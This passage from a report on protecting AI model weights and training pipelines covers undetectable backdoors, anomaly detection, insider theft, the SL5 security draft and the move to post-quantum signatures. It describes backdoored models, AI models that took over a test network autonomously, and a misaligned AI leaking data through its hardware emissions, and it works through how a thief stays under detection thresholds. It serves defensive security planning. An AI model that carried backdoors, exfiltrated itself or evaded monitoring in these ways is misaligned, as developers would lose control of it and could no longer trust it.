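*f′*(*x*) = *f*(*x*), otherwise

A tester who can query both models but cannot forge signatures will never find an input on which they differ. Someone who inspects the weights might still notice the components that check signatures.

The second construction withstands even that, for certain simple networks that start from random numbers. The attacker draws those numbers from a special distribution instead of the usual one, then trains the model honestly. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. An inspector with all the weights and training data therefore cannot distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one.

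The theorem has limited reach in practice. It assumes an attacker who controls training, such as an outside contractor or an intruder on the training cluster, so somebody who only publishes web pages cannot use either construction. The second proof covers networks with a single layer of random features and does not extend to the large language models that developers release. The theorem also does not show that ordinary backdoors are undetectable, and the probes found some of them easily. However, it does mean that a developer cannot rely on inspection alone to certify a model that somebody else trained.

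The second construction can also go undetected when the developer replays a training run to check for tampering. If an intruder chose the random starting numbers and the developer reuses them in the replay, the results will match. The developer can prevent this by drawing the numbers on a separate machine that the training cluster's administrators do not control, and recording them before training begins.

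## Anomaly detection and its false alarms

Signatures, enclaves and data filters are meant to stop an attack. Anomaly detection looks for an attack already under way by comparing what people and machines are doing with what they normally do. It needs no description of the attack, so it can catch an intruder whose tools nobody has seen before. But it also raises an alarm when an honest employee does something unusual.

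### From a log entry to a disconnected machine

A typical system works in five steps:

1. Every machine sends records of its activity to a central store. An intruder on one of those machines should not be able to edit the store, as DigiNotar's intruder could.
2. Software uses several weeks of records to work out what is normal for each account, machine and key.
3. It scores each new event by how far the event departs from that pattern.
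4. Analysts investigate the events that score above a threshold.
5. If an alarm looks real, the analysts contain the intruder by disconnecting the machine, suspending the account or blocking the key.

The simplest score counts standard deviations from the average:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

Suppose a server sends out 40 gigabytes a day on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A day with 70 gigabytes is 6 standard deviations above the average. If the daily totals follow a bell curve, a threshold of 3.1 standard deviations above the average flags about one ordinary day in a thousand. Real traffic has more extreme days than the curve predicts, so false alarms would be more common.

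A patient thief can stay under the threshold by copying the model out slowly. A one-terabyte model compressed to a sixteenth of its size is 62.5 gigabytes. A thief who sends an extra 10 gigabytes a day scores only 2 and finishes within a week. Checking weekly totals as well would catch this, because 70 extra gigabytes in a week scores about 5.3. But a thief who takes one gigabyte a day needs about nine weeks, and even the nine-week total scores only about 1.6.

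An AI developer has several kinds of activity to watch, and each produces innocent surprises.

| Activity | Possible sign of an attack | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Logins | An account connects at 3 a.m. from a new country | The employee is travelling |
| Key use | A signing request arrives with no release planned | Engineers are rushing out a fix |
| Large transfers | A machine sends ten times its usual volume | Staff are moving checkpoints to new storage |
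| Changes to data | Somebody edits a dataset after screening | A contractor is correcting mistakes |
| Training jobs | A job reads weights that its owner has never used | The owner has joined another project |

AI agents make normal activity harder to define because a company can start hundreds of them overnight. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) cites a security vendor's figures showing that AI-related alerts rose by 685 per cent between February and June 2026, and that 94.1 per cent of them were noise. Detection software can also learn a wrong baseline if an intruder is already inside when it learns what is normal, because it then counts the intruder's activity as normal.

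### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are so rare that even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' theorem to the problem. The chance that an alarm is real is

P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) / P(alarm)

where P(alarm) includes both real and false alarms. Suppose a developer logs a million events a day and ten of them are hostile. The detector catches 99 per cent of hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent ones. It then raises 9.9 real alarms a day on average and about 1,000 false ones:

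P(attack | alarm) = 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.01

Only about 1 per cent of the alarms are real. Investigating every alarm for ten minutes would occupy 21 analysts for an eight-hour day.

Even if a detector caught every hostile event, false alarms would still outnumber real ones by 100 to one. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would raise the share of real alarms to 9 per cent, and raising it to half would require a rate of about one in 100,000. Axelsson therefore concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. The assumption of ten hostile events every day also favours the detector. If an intruder were active on only one day a year, about one alarm in 37,000 would be real.

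False alarms can keep analysts from noticing a real attack. In August 2026 CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, described simulated attacks on two organisations that had asked for them. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that thousands of false alarms, some rated as more serious than the real ones, hid the testers' activity at a government organisation. Analysts there reviewed some of the real alerts but marked them as false because they could not work out who owned the system involved, according to *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026). The testers read the analysts' email to check that nobody had noticed them.

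At a water organisation, analysts isolated three hacked workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The testers then arranged to be let back in to examine the rest of the defences, and took over that network too. Two cases are too few to show how common either outcome is. However, CISA (2023) had earlier tested an organisation with mature security, which never detected the testers, even when they tried to trigger a response.

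The agency advises organisations to establish what is normal and filter out alerts about routine activity. That would probably have helped the government organisation, but the filter may also remove the few signs of an intruder acting like an administrator. An analyst filtering alerts this way might reasonably have switched off the noisy State Department alert that exposed Storm-0558.

### Combining signals and setting decoys

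Requiring two detectors to agree can remove most of the false alarms. If a second detector is as accurate as the first and the two make mistakes independently, both will flag about 9.8 of the ten hostile events but only about one innocent event in a million, which reduces false alarms from 1,000 a day to about one.

In practice, detectors tend to be wrong about the same events. An engineer who logs in from a hotel at midnight triggers both the alarm for unusual places and the alarm for unusual hours, so the second alarm adds little evidence. If the first detector raises 1,000 false alarms a day and a tenth of them also set off the second, requiring both to fire still leaves 100 false alarms a day.

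A decoy is a file, account or key that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so it causes few false alarms. One example is a folder named after an unreleased model and filled with random numbers. Suppose somebody opens it by accident once a month, and each hostile event has a 2 per cent chance of touching it. With ten hostile events a day, staff would get about six real alarms and one false one a month.

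| Method | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Two that must agree, with independent errors | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |
| Two that must agree, with a tenth of false alarms shared | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| One decoy | 0.2 | 0.03 | 86% |

Each improvement has a drawback. When two detectors must agree, an intruder who evades either one avoids the alarm. If a careful attacker has a 50% chance of evading each detector, the pair catches only a quarter of the attacker's actions. Alerting when either detector fires would catch three-quarters of them but double the false alarms. Decoys catch only intruders who explore, so they do little against an insider who knows where the real weights are. An intruder may also read the security team's email, as the testers did, so the team has to keep its list of decoys hidden.

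Grouping alarms by account helps because an intruder usually does several suspicious things. Suppose the million events come from 5,000 accounts, with 200 events each, and all ten hostile events come from one stolen account. If the false alarms are scattered at random, only about six honest accounts a day will set off three or more. Analysts who look only at accounts with at least three alarms then have about seven to investigate, including the stolen one. But false alarms often come in bursts. If one employee in a hundred starts a new project each day and sets off several alarms, analysts have another 50 honest accounts to check.

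Analysts can also wait for more evidence before they act. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies based on waiting times. It notes that acting on every signal is expensive and that ignoring signals makes the detector useless. Waiting means fewer honest employees lose access, but it gives a real intruder more time.

### How long intruders stay unseen

Dwell time is the period between a break-in and its discovery. Mandiant, Google's incident-investigation company, publishes the best-known figures. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who had got themselves hired. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of investigations and learned from somebody else in the rest.

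Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise largely to intruders who hide in edge devices, such as the routers and remote-access gateways that connect a company to the internet. These devices usually cannot run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. Intruders using one backdoor, BRICKSTORM, stayed for nearly 400 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so when they found the backdoor, they could no longer see how the intruders had got in. Kutscher recommends keeping logs for much longer.

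The sample contains only discovered intrusions that Mandiant investigated. It omits spies whom nobody has caught, so the true median for espionage is probably longer than 122 days. A bias in the other direction is that a company that catches an intruder within minutes may never call Mandiant. The 14-day median also covers criminals, including ransomware gangs, who reveal themselves when they demand payment, so the 122-day median is more relevant to a developer worried about states.

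In a joint advisory carried by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024), US agencies reported indications that the Chinese state hacking group Volt Typhoon had kept access to the networks of some critical infrastructure operators for at least five years. The group studied each organisation before and after breaking in, and adapted its methods to what it found. It relied heavily on administrative tools already installed on the machines, a practice that security specialists call living off the land.

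An intruder may use the same tools that an administrator uses every day, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar programs finds nothing. Analysts have to determine whether the administrator had a reason to run a particular command on a particular machine. They can check the command against an approved work ticket or phone the administrator. Both checks are slow, and an intruder who controls the ticket system can create an approved ticket for the command.

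### A hardened network with nobody watching

In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published a test of a network that had defences but no security team. It had spent five months building the network, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The network followed many standard defensive practices, and specialists had reviewed its design. The institute's earlier simulations contained a weak route for the attacker to find, but this one had no deliberate way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

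| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to the institute, the two successful models formed and tested their own hypotheses and built new tools, which it had not seen models do in its simulations before.

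Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than planned, but no login details, so they started roughly where an intruder with a foothold would. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left less to search but also fewer ways in. The models had no internet access.

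Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was there to investigate an alarm or disconnect a machine. The preventive layers alone delayed GPT-6.2 Astra by a median of 15.4 hours. That delay is valuable to a company whose analysts respond in 20 minutes, if the attack sets off an alarm they recognise. The test doesn't show whether the attack would have done so, because the models had no defenders to hide from.

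A typical run cost $168, well below the $1,000 limit for a hobbyist's operation on RAND's 2024 scale. The $168 excludes the cost of building the model or obtaining a version without safeguards, which a state could afford more easily than a hobbyist. An attacker paying so little per attempt can make many at once, and each one adds to the alarms that analysts must sort through.

### Responding before the harm is done

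Detection prevents harm only if

time to detect + time to contain < time to do the harm

and the right-hand side varies enormously between attacks on an AI developer.

| Attack | Time to do the harm | Best chance to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying one terabyte of weights at 1 megabit per second | 93 days, or about 6 if the thief compresses the file 16 times | During the transfer |
| Signing one altered model | Less than a second to sign | Before the serving machines load the file |
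| Poisoning training data | Months, until the trigger appears | Before release |

A bandwidth cap gives analysts time to stop a theft of model weights. If they cut the connection after 20 minutes, the thief has 150 megabytes, or 0.24 per cent of the compressed file, which is far too little to run the model. If he stays unseen for 122 days, he can send the whole terabyte uncompressed. With a looser cap of 93 megabits per second, OpenAI's estimated average output of text, he could send more than a fifth of the compressed file in 20 minutes.

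A malicious signature leaves no time to react, because the attacker has what he needs as soon as the signing device produces it. The developer can have the serving machines wait, for instance 24 hours after a signature appears in the log, before they load a new model. This gives staff time to notice an unplanned release. The delay also holds up urgent fixes, so the developer needs a faster route for emergencies, which should require more approvals than usual.

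Automatic containment acts faster than any analyst, but with the single detector in the example it would interrupt about 1,000 legitimate actions a day. An attacker who wanted to slow the developer down could also set off alarms on purpose to trigger a shutdown of training runs. Automatic responses are safer where a mistake is easy to reverse, such as pausing a transfer out of a weight enclave for an hour. Shutting down a training cluster by mistake could be very disruptive.

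A developer has months to respond to poisoned training data, but the attack produces almost no signs to detect. The developer's software downloads a web page, as it does millions of times a day, and no account or machine behaves unusually. If the model's hidden behaviour appears a year later, investigators will need records of where each document came from, and a company that keeps logs for only 90 days will have deleted them. A probe may raise an alarm when somebody uses the trigger, but the attacker may already have used the model by the time the developer withdraws it.

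## Staff, suppliers and cryptography that several layers share

Analysts who investigate alarms rely on logs, and the administrator who maintains those logs may also run the build system and the signing service. That person could alter a model during the build, sign it and delete the log entries. An attacker who bribes, blackmails or hacks this administrator gets past all three controls.

Suppose an attacker has an independent 0.02 chance of controlling each administrator. If three systems each have a different administrator, the chance of controlling all three is 0.02³ = 0.000008. If one person runs them all, the chance is 0.02, or 2,500 times higher. A developer can look for such overlaps by listing every layer that each administrator's account can switch off. Accounts that can reset other people's passwords belong at the top of the list, because they can take over the other accounts.

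### Two insiders

Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris, develops hacking tools for the US government and its allies. In October 2025 its general manager, Peter Williams, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. Over about three years he had taken at least eight components of the company's tools and sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. Prosecutors said he had full administrator access to the secure network, and that when the company learned of a leak, it put him in charge of the investigation. So the access controls, the logs and the internal inquiry all depended on him. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

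Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets, had less access and used simpler methods. According to the indictment, he pasted text from internal files into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office door while he was in China, so entry records showed him at work. The uploads began in May 2022, and Google discovered them only at the end of 2023. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets.

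### Vetting and its limits

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on how close the job is to the most valuable models and the systems that protect them. Everyone fills in a long background questionnaire modelled on the US government's security clearance form, and the requirements increase with the level.

| Sensitivity level | What the company checks | What the employee accepts |
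|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The questionnaire and periodic criminal-record checks | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| 3 | The questionnaire, with closer monitoring | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Also interviews with the employee and with references | Also giving notice of travel |
| 5 | The same interviews, with intensive monitoring of work on sensitive systems | Also special rules for custodians of model weights, and restrictions after leaving |

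The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

A private company's vetting cannot match a government clearance because the company lacks a government's powers. It can use only sources legally open to private employers, which exclude intelligence files. Applicants who lie to an employer usually risk only the job, whereas lying on the government's form is a federal crime. American law also bars most private employers from requiring lie-detector tests, although the value of those tests is disputed. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5, and suggest that developers may need classified contracts, information from the government or new laws.

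Government vetting would not solve the problem either. Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, whose staff need high-level clearances. Vetting examines a person's past, but an honest employee can fall into debt or be threatened years later. Splitting administrators' rights still helps when vetting fails, because the attacker then needs several corrupt people instead of one.

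The draft also counts a misaligned or compromised AI model as an insider, but leaves specific defences to later versions. Such a model could also cause more than one layer to fail if the developer uses copies of it both to review code and to read logs.

### Techniques that leave in conversation

Research techniques are harder to protect from insiders than weights are. In a 2026 RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the important idea behind a technique is often compact and can leak through a conversation, a visible screen or a researcher's memory. The experts they consulted rated human-intelligence methods as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the weakest.

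Algorithmic techniques are worth stealing. According to RAND, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a year of improvements reduces the computing power needed by a factor of 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8, so a rival who learned them could do the same work with about a third of the chips.

RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing the research so that few people know all of it. At the two highest levels, this involves isolated offices and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, and some of the measures may need government help. Compartments have drawbacks for security as well as for research. A reviewer who does not know a project's purpose is less likely to recognise sabotage in a change to its training code.

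### Suppliers behind several layers

Most companies use a single identity provider, a service that handles logins to all their other systems. An intruder who controls it could log in as the log administrator, the build engineer and each of the five people who approve releases. The Storm-0558 group had similar access within Exchange Online, where it could open almost any mailbox with a forged login. Approvers should therefore sign with keys stored on their own devices, which an intruder cannot use just by logging in as them.

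Security software can also be a shared weakness, because companies install it on nearly all their computers and give it privileged access. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. This was an accident, but an attacker who controlled the same kind of update could have run code on a customer's signing servers, approvers' laptops and log store at once.

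Buying different brands may not help if they contain the same parts. In 2024 the security company Binarly reported that hundreds of computer models from makers including Acer, Dell and Supermicro trusted test keys from a single firmware supplier, AMI. The certificates for some of these keys were marked "DO NOT TRUST", and one of the secret keys had leaked. The Infineon flaw behind EUCLEAK may have affected both a popular login device and a small signing module, so an approver's key and the developer's key could have shared a weakness.

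The SL5 draft calls for developers to keep a list of suppliers ranked by importance and to trace critical parts back through their suppliers' suppliers. It also calls for several sources for critical components "where feasible", a significant qualification for AI chips because few companies make the leading ones. The US government catalogue on which the draft is based adds that diverse equipment is more complicated to run, which can lead to mistakes.

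### Two encryptors with one algorithm

The draft is stricter about the links between a developer's sites, which need two encryptors in series from different makers, a practice the NSA calls the Rule of Two. The second device encrypts the first one's output, so someone who taps the cable and exploits a flaw in the second device finds only data that the first has encrypted.

This arrangement does not protect against a weakness in an algorithm that both devices use. Both must pass the same certification, FIPS 140-3, so their makers choose from the same list of approved algorithms.

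Suppose each product has a 0.05 chance of containing a flaw that the attacker can exploit, and the algorithm has a 0.01 chance of being weak. With one encryptor, the chance that the attacker reads the traffic is

P = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 0.06

and with two it is

P = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05² ≈ 0.012

The second device is well worth buying, but the shared algorithm now accounts for about four-fifths of the remaining risk. Adding a device from a third maker with the same algorithm would barely change the total. It would be better for the two devices to establish their keys in different ways, for instance with one using a newer algorithm and the other using secret keys that staff carry between the sites.

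The draft also requires encrypted traffic from a weight enclave to run through hardened, alarmed conduits when it leaves the protected area, which adds a layer of protection that does not depend on the encryption. Such conduits are practical between neighbouring buildings but hardly between cities, and the draft lists the security of long-distance links as an open question.

### One signature algorithm under every layer

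Signing systems have the same problem. Many of them use an elliptic curve called P-256, on which the public key is

*pk* = *sk* × *G*

where *G* is a fixed point on the curve and the multiplication means adding *G* to itself *sk* times by special rules. Computing *pk* from *sk* is easy. The best published way to go back from *pk* to *sk* takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is far beyond any computer.

Every serving machine has the public key. If somebody found a much faster way to work out the secret key from it, they could make valid signatures without opening the signing module, getting the approvers to sign anything or taking the offline computer out of its safe.

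Requiring several approvals would help little against an attacker who can compute approvers' private keys. Computing three keys costs at most three times as much as computing one, whereas recruiting three people is far harder than recruiting one. A threshold scheme is worse in this respect because it has only one public key to attack. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) lists FROST and BLS, two families of elliptic-curve signatures used for threshold signing, among the schemes whose status is unclear.

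P-256 is also common in the tools an AI developer is likely to use. In 2025 Sigstore's standard programs created P-256 keys by default, and OpenSSF's model-signing software used Sigstore unless the user chose another method. Intel's protected environments signed their attestations with P-256, and most physical login keys used it too. Sigstore's certificates last only about ten minutes, so an attacker who needs a week to compute a signer's key gets it too late, provided a log proves when each signature was made. But the log's and the certificate authority's own keys last for years. A developer should therefore sign its log with a different algorithm from the one it uses for its models.

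### The warnings of December 2026

This danger became much less theoretical on 2 December 2026, when the NSA (2026) urged operators of the US government's most sensitive networks to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand a future quantum computer. It cited discoveries by AI companies "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said jointly that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. The agencies did not name the companies or the algorithms.

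Three days later the companies identified themselves as Anthropic and OpenAI. In a joint statement, they said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, and that they would finish moving their own systems to new algorithms in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the companies' and the government's statements as coordinated, so neither independently confirms the other.

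Circumstantial evidence points to P-256, although no official statement names it. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) noticed that the NSA had told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two larger ones, P-384 and P-521. He concluded that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Matishak and Martin offer the more innocent explanation that none of the listed algorithms was approved for national-security systems anyway. But Garrett (2026) points out in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA still tolerates 2,048-bit RSA in old systems, although it also lacks that approval and is usually estimated to be weaker than P-256.

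Google then acted as if P-256 were the weaker of the two. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, calculates that about 23 per cent of unexpired web certificates depend on such a key, and that Google's own authority issued about two-thirds of those certificates. Google would be unlikely to impose that much work on itself without a reason. The rule does not cover a website's own key or a company's private certificate authority, so an AI developer has to check its internal systems itself.

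Other claims rest on weaker evidence, much of it collected by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Some cryptography in use has a newly found weakness | Statements by the US and UK governments, Anthropic and OpenAI | Confirmed |
| P-256 is weaker than people thought | The NSA's list, Chrome's plan, and an unnamed source of the security writer Bruce Schneier | Likely |
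| Other 256-bit curves are weaker too | Readings of the same list by Valsorda and Garrett | Plausible |
| RSA is weaker | Advice from the head of Cloudflare to assume so; the NSA still accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap | Little evidence |
| A demonstration is at least six months away | Unnamed sources of the consultant Marin Ivezic | Rumour |
| An *N*-bit curve takes 2^(*N*/3) steps to break, not 2^(*N*/2) | Speculation relayed by the mathematician John D. Cook | Rumour |

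If the last rumour is right, breaking a P-256 key takes about 2⁸⁵ steps, seven trillion times fewer than before. A cluster that performed 10¹⁵ steps a second would still need about 1,500 years. Breaking P-384 would take 2¹²⁸ steps, the strength that P-256 was supposed to have, which would explain why the NSA still accepts it. The rumour fits the public facts, but so might other explanations. int08h asks whether an attacker could compute one huge table and reuse it against many keys, so that breaking the second key would take much less computation than breaking the first.

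The secrecy creates a new target for states. Anthropic and OpenAI each hold an unpublished method that a foreign agency would want, and a mathematical idea is even easier to carry out of a building than a training technique. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that Reuters reported the NSA had also halted AI cryptography research at the labs. Soghoian argues that such a halt will not work, and a state with a capable model could indeed look for the same weaknesses.

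### Post-quantum and hash-based signatures

The NSA's preferred replacement for signatures is ML-DSA, which relies on a problem about lattices, or regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its public key consists of a table of numbers *A* and a list

*t* = *A* × *s* + *e*

where *s* and *e* are secret lists of small numbers. Without *e*, anyone could find *s* with school algebra. The small errors in *e* make the problem extremely hard, as far as anyone knows. To keep keys short, ML-DSA gives *A* a repeating structure, which might also give an attacker something to exploit.

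On 30 November 2026, two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers judged the attack to need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. Anthropic agreed that the result had no practical consequences but said it lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices. Valsorda draws the opposite lesson, because the labs have been attacking the new standards and this is the best they found. Both views are reasonable, but the NSA's rules for national-security systems allow only lattice-based algorithms for general use. If a developer moves every layer to ML-DSA, the layers will still share a single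 algorithm.

Hash-based signatures avoid lattices and elliptic curves altogether. The simplest version, which Leslie Lamport invented in the 1970s, works as follows:

1. The signer picks 256 pairs of random secret numbers, one pair for each bit of a SHA-256 hash, and publishes the hashes of all 512 numbers.
2. To sign a file, the signer goes through the bits of its hash and reveals the first number of the pair for a 0 and the second for a 1.
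3. The verifier hashes the 256 revealed numbers and compares the results with the published list.

To sign a different file, a forger would need numbers that the signer has not revealed, and getting them would require reversing the hash function. The developer already relies on a hash function whenever it signs a model, so this method adds almost no new assumption.

Each key must sign only once, because every further signature reveals more of the secret numbers. After *m* signatures on unrelated files, the number of pairs with one number still secret is on average

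256 × 2^(1−*m*)

which is 128 after two signatures and 32 after four. A forger would then need a file whose hash happens to match at those 32 positions, which a computer can easily find. Practical schemes join many one-time keys under a single public key. Two of them, LMS and XMSS, require the signer to keep count of which keys it has used. If a signing module fails and staff restore an old backup, the count goes back and the module may use a key twice. SLH-DSA, a NIST standard, avoids counting by choosing from an enormous number of keys, but its signatures are larger.

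| Algorithm | What it relies on | Signature size |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA with P-256 | Elliptic curves | 64 bytes |
| RSA, 3,072 bits | Factoring large numbers | 384 bytes |
| ML-DSA, largest version | Structured lattices | 4,627 bytes |
| SLH-DSA, smallest version | Hash functions | 7,856 bytes |

Hurst, who founded Google's certificate authority, explains that it chose P-256 partly because small signatures sped up billions of web connections. An AI developer that signs a few one-terabyte files a week would not notice an eight-kilobyte signature.

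### Requiring two unrelated signatures

A hybrid combines two algorithms so that an attacker has to break both. For a signature, the serving machine loads a model only if

Verify₁(*pk*₁, *h*, *s*₁) passes **and** Verify₂(*pk*₂, *h*, *s*₂) passes.

Suppose that during the life of the keys the first algorithm has a 0.05 chance of failing and the second a 0.02 chance, independently. The chance that both fail is 0.001. Many systems do something different while they change algorithms, and accept either signature so that old machines keep working. The chance that an attacker can forge one of them is then

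P = 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.069

which is worse than using either algorithm alone. Valsorda makes the same point about logins and certificates, which are secure only when the machines no longer trust any weak key.

The two algorithms should rely on different mathematics. RSA with ML-DSA is a reasonable pair for now, but a large quantum computer would break RSA and leave only ML-DSA, which is lattice-based. ML-DSA with SLH-DSA should last longer. Both algorithms would still sign a hash of the model, so the developer could use a different hash function for each. The developer should also keep the two keys in modules from different makers, under different administrators. Otherwise, a flaw in one product or one corrupt employee could be enough to produce both signatures.

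Encryption needs a hybrid sooner than signatures do, because an eavesdropper can record traffic today and decrypt it years later, while a forged signature is useful only as long as some machine still trusts the old key. The usual hybrid for web connections mixes a secret from an elliptic curve with one from the lattice algorithm ML-KEM, so an attacker needs both secrets to read the traffic. The NSA had long discouraged hybrids but now allows this one, and Valsorda takes the change as a sign of urgency.

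Hardware may be the slowest part to change. Garrett notes that most security chips in computers more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA. He argues that a weak key inside such a chip may still be safer than a strong key on a disk, if breaking the algorithm costs more than the tens of thousands of dollars it takes to open the chip. This argument is weaker against a state, which can afford either attack and may prefer the one that needs no access to the machine. AI accelerators pose the same problem on a larger scale, since the SL5 draft calls for each one to carry an identity key from the factory. The NSA warns that devices whose built-in algorithms cannot be updated may need replacing. Developers ordering chips for 2028 should therefore make support for new algorithms a contract requirement. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*,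 calls the ability to change algorithms, rather than faith in any single one, the real measure of readiness.

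## A full set of layers tested against five routes of attack

The most complete public plan for combining these controls is the SL5 draft, which Thiergart and colleagues published as version 0.1 in March 2026. They lead a non-profit task force that began work a year earlier and has about 100 people in its technical group, including security engineers from AI developers. Contributors include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, though contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

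### What the SL5 draft covers

The draft divides security into five streams, each with questions that Thiergart and colleagues could not settle.

| Stream | Main requirements | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Network | No outside connections; isolated weight enclaves with a cap on outgoing data | Can anyone secure long-distance links against a state? |
| Physical | Shielded rooms with guarded entrances | Does a company's own certificate for its rooms mean much? |
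| Machine | Accelerators that protect weights from a hostile host | Will such chips exist in time? |
| Personnel | Five levels of vetting; two people for critical actions | Is private vetting enough? |
| Supply chain | Supplier checks, hardware inspection, screening of outside data | Can anyone reliably detect poisoned data? |

The physical stream borrows US government rules for rooms where intelligence staff handle secret material. These rooms normally have no windows, and nobody may bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Racks that run the most sensitive models also need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. One reason is that an advanced AI model might vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out of the building.

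Version 0.1 contains 43 controls, written as additions to the US government's catalogue. Thiergart and colleagues chose measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. They want developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. A developer that implemented all 43 controls would still fall short of SL5, because it requires others too. Most of those will come from existing government standards, and later versions will list them.

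Some requirements make others harder to meet. If either of the two encryptors on a link between sites breaks, the link has to shut down so that no unprotected data gets through. If each encryptor works 99 per cent of the time, the link works about 98 per cent. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet worked out how to add spares. The ban on fast network links between weight enclaves could also make it impossible to train one model at several sites, so Thiergart and colleagues offer a speculative suggestion to carry each day's training updates between sites on encrypted drives.

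### Ten layers and five routes

Suppose a developer has every control discussed so far, including those in the draft. A state-level attacker could copy the weights over the network, get an altered model released under a valid signature, poison the data the developer collects, recruit an insider, or use the model's answers to copy it.

In the table, "prevents" means a layer can stop at least one form of the attack outright. "Slows" means it adds time or work, and "detects" means it gives staff a chance to notice the attack. The entries are judgements about what a developer can count on against a state.

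| Layer | Weights copied over the network | Altered model, valid signature | Poisoned data | Recruited insider | Copying through outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing keys in modules, root keys offline | Misses | Slows | Misses | Slows | Misses |
| Approval by several people | Slows | Prevents | Misses | Prevents | Misses |
| Confidential computing | Slows | Misses | Misses | Slows | Misses |
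| Weight enclaves with capped output | Slows | Slows | Misses | Slows | Misses |
| Signed build records and replay | Misses | Prevents | Misses | Detects | Misses |
| Data screening | Misses | Misses | Slows | Misses | Misses |
| Behavioural tests and probes | Misses | Detects | Detects | Misses | Misses |
| Anomaly detection | Detects | Detects | Misses | Detects | Detects |
| Vetting and divided administrator rights | Slows | Slows | Misses | Slows | Misses |
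| Customer checks and rewritten answers | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Slows |

Seven of the ten layers help against an altered model, and seven help against an insider. Only two help against poisoned data, and two against copying the model through its outputs. Neither of these last two attacks requires a break-in, so the most expensive layers, such as the enclaves and the guarded rooms, don't stop them.

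The protection against copying weights depends partly on a business decision, because under the draft the developer designates which models need SL5 protection. If it sells access to a slightly weaker model from ordinary data centres, that model's weights have a much looser cap on outgoing data, and they may be good enough for a thief.

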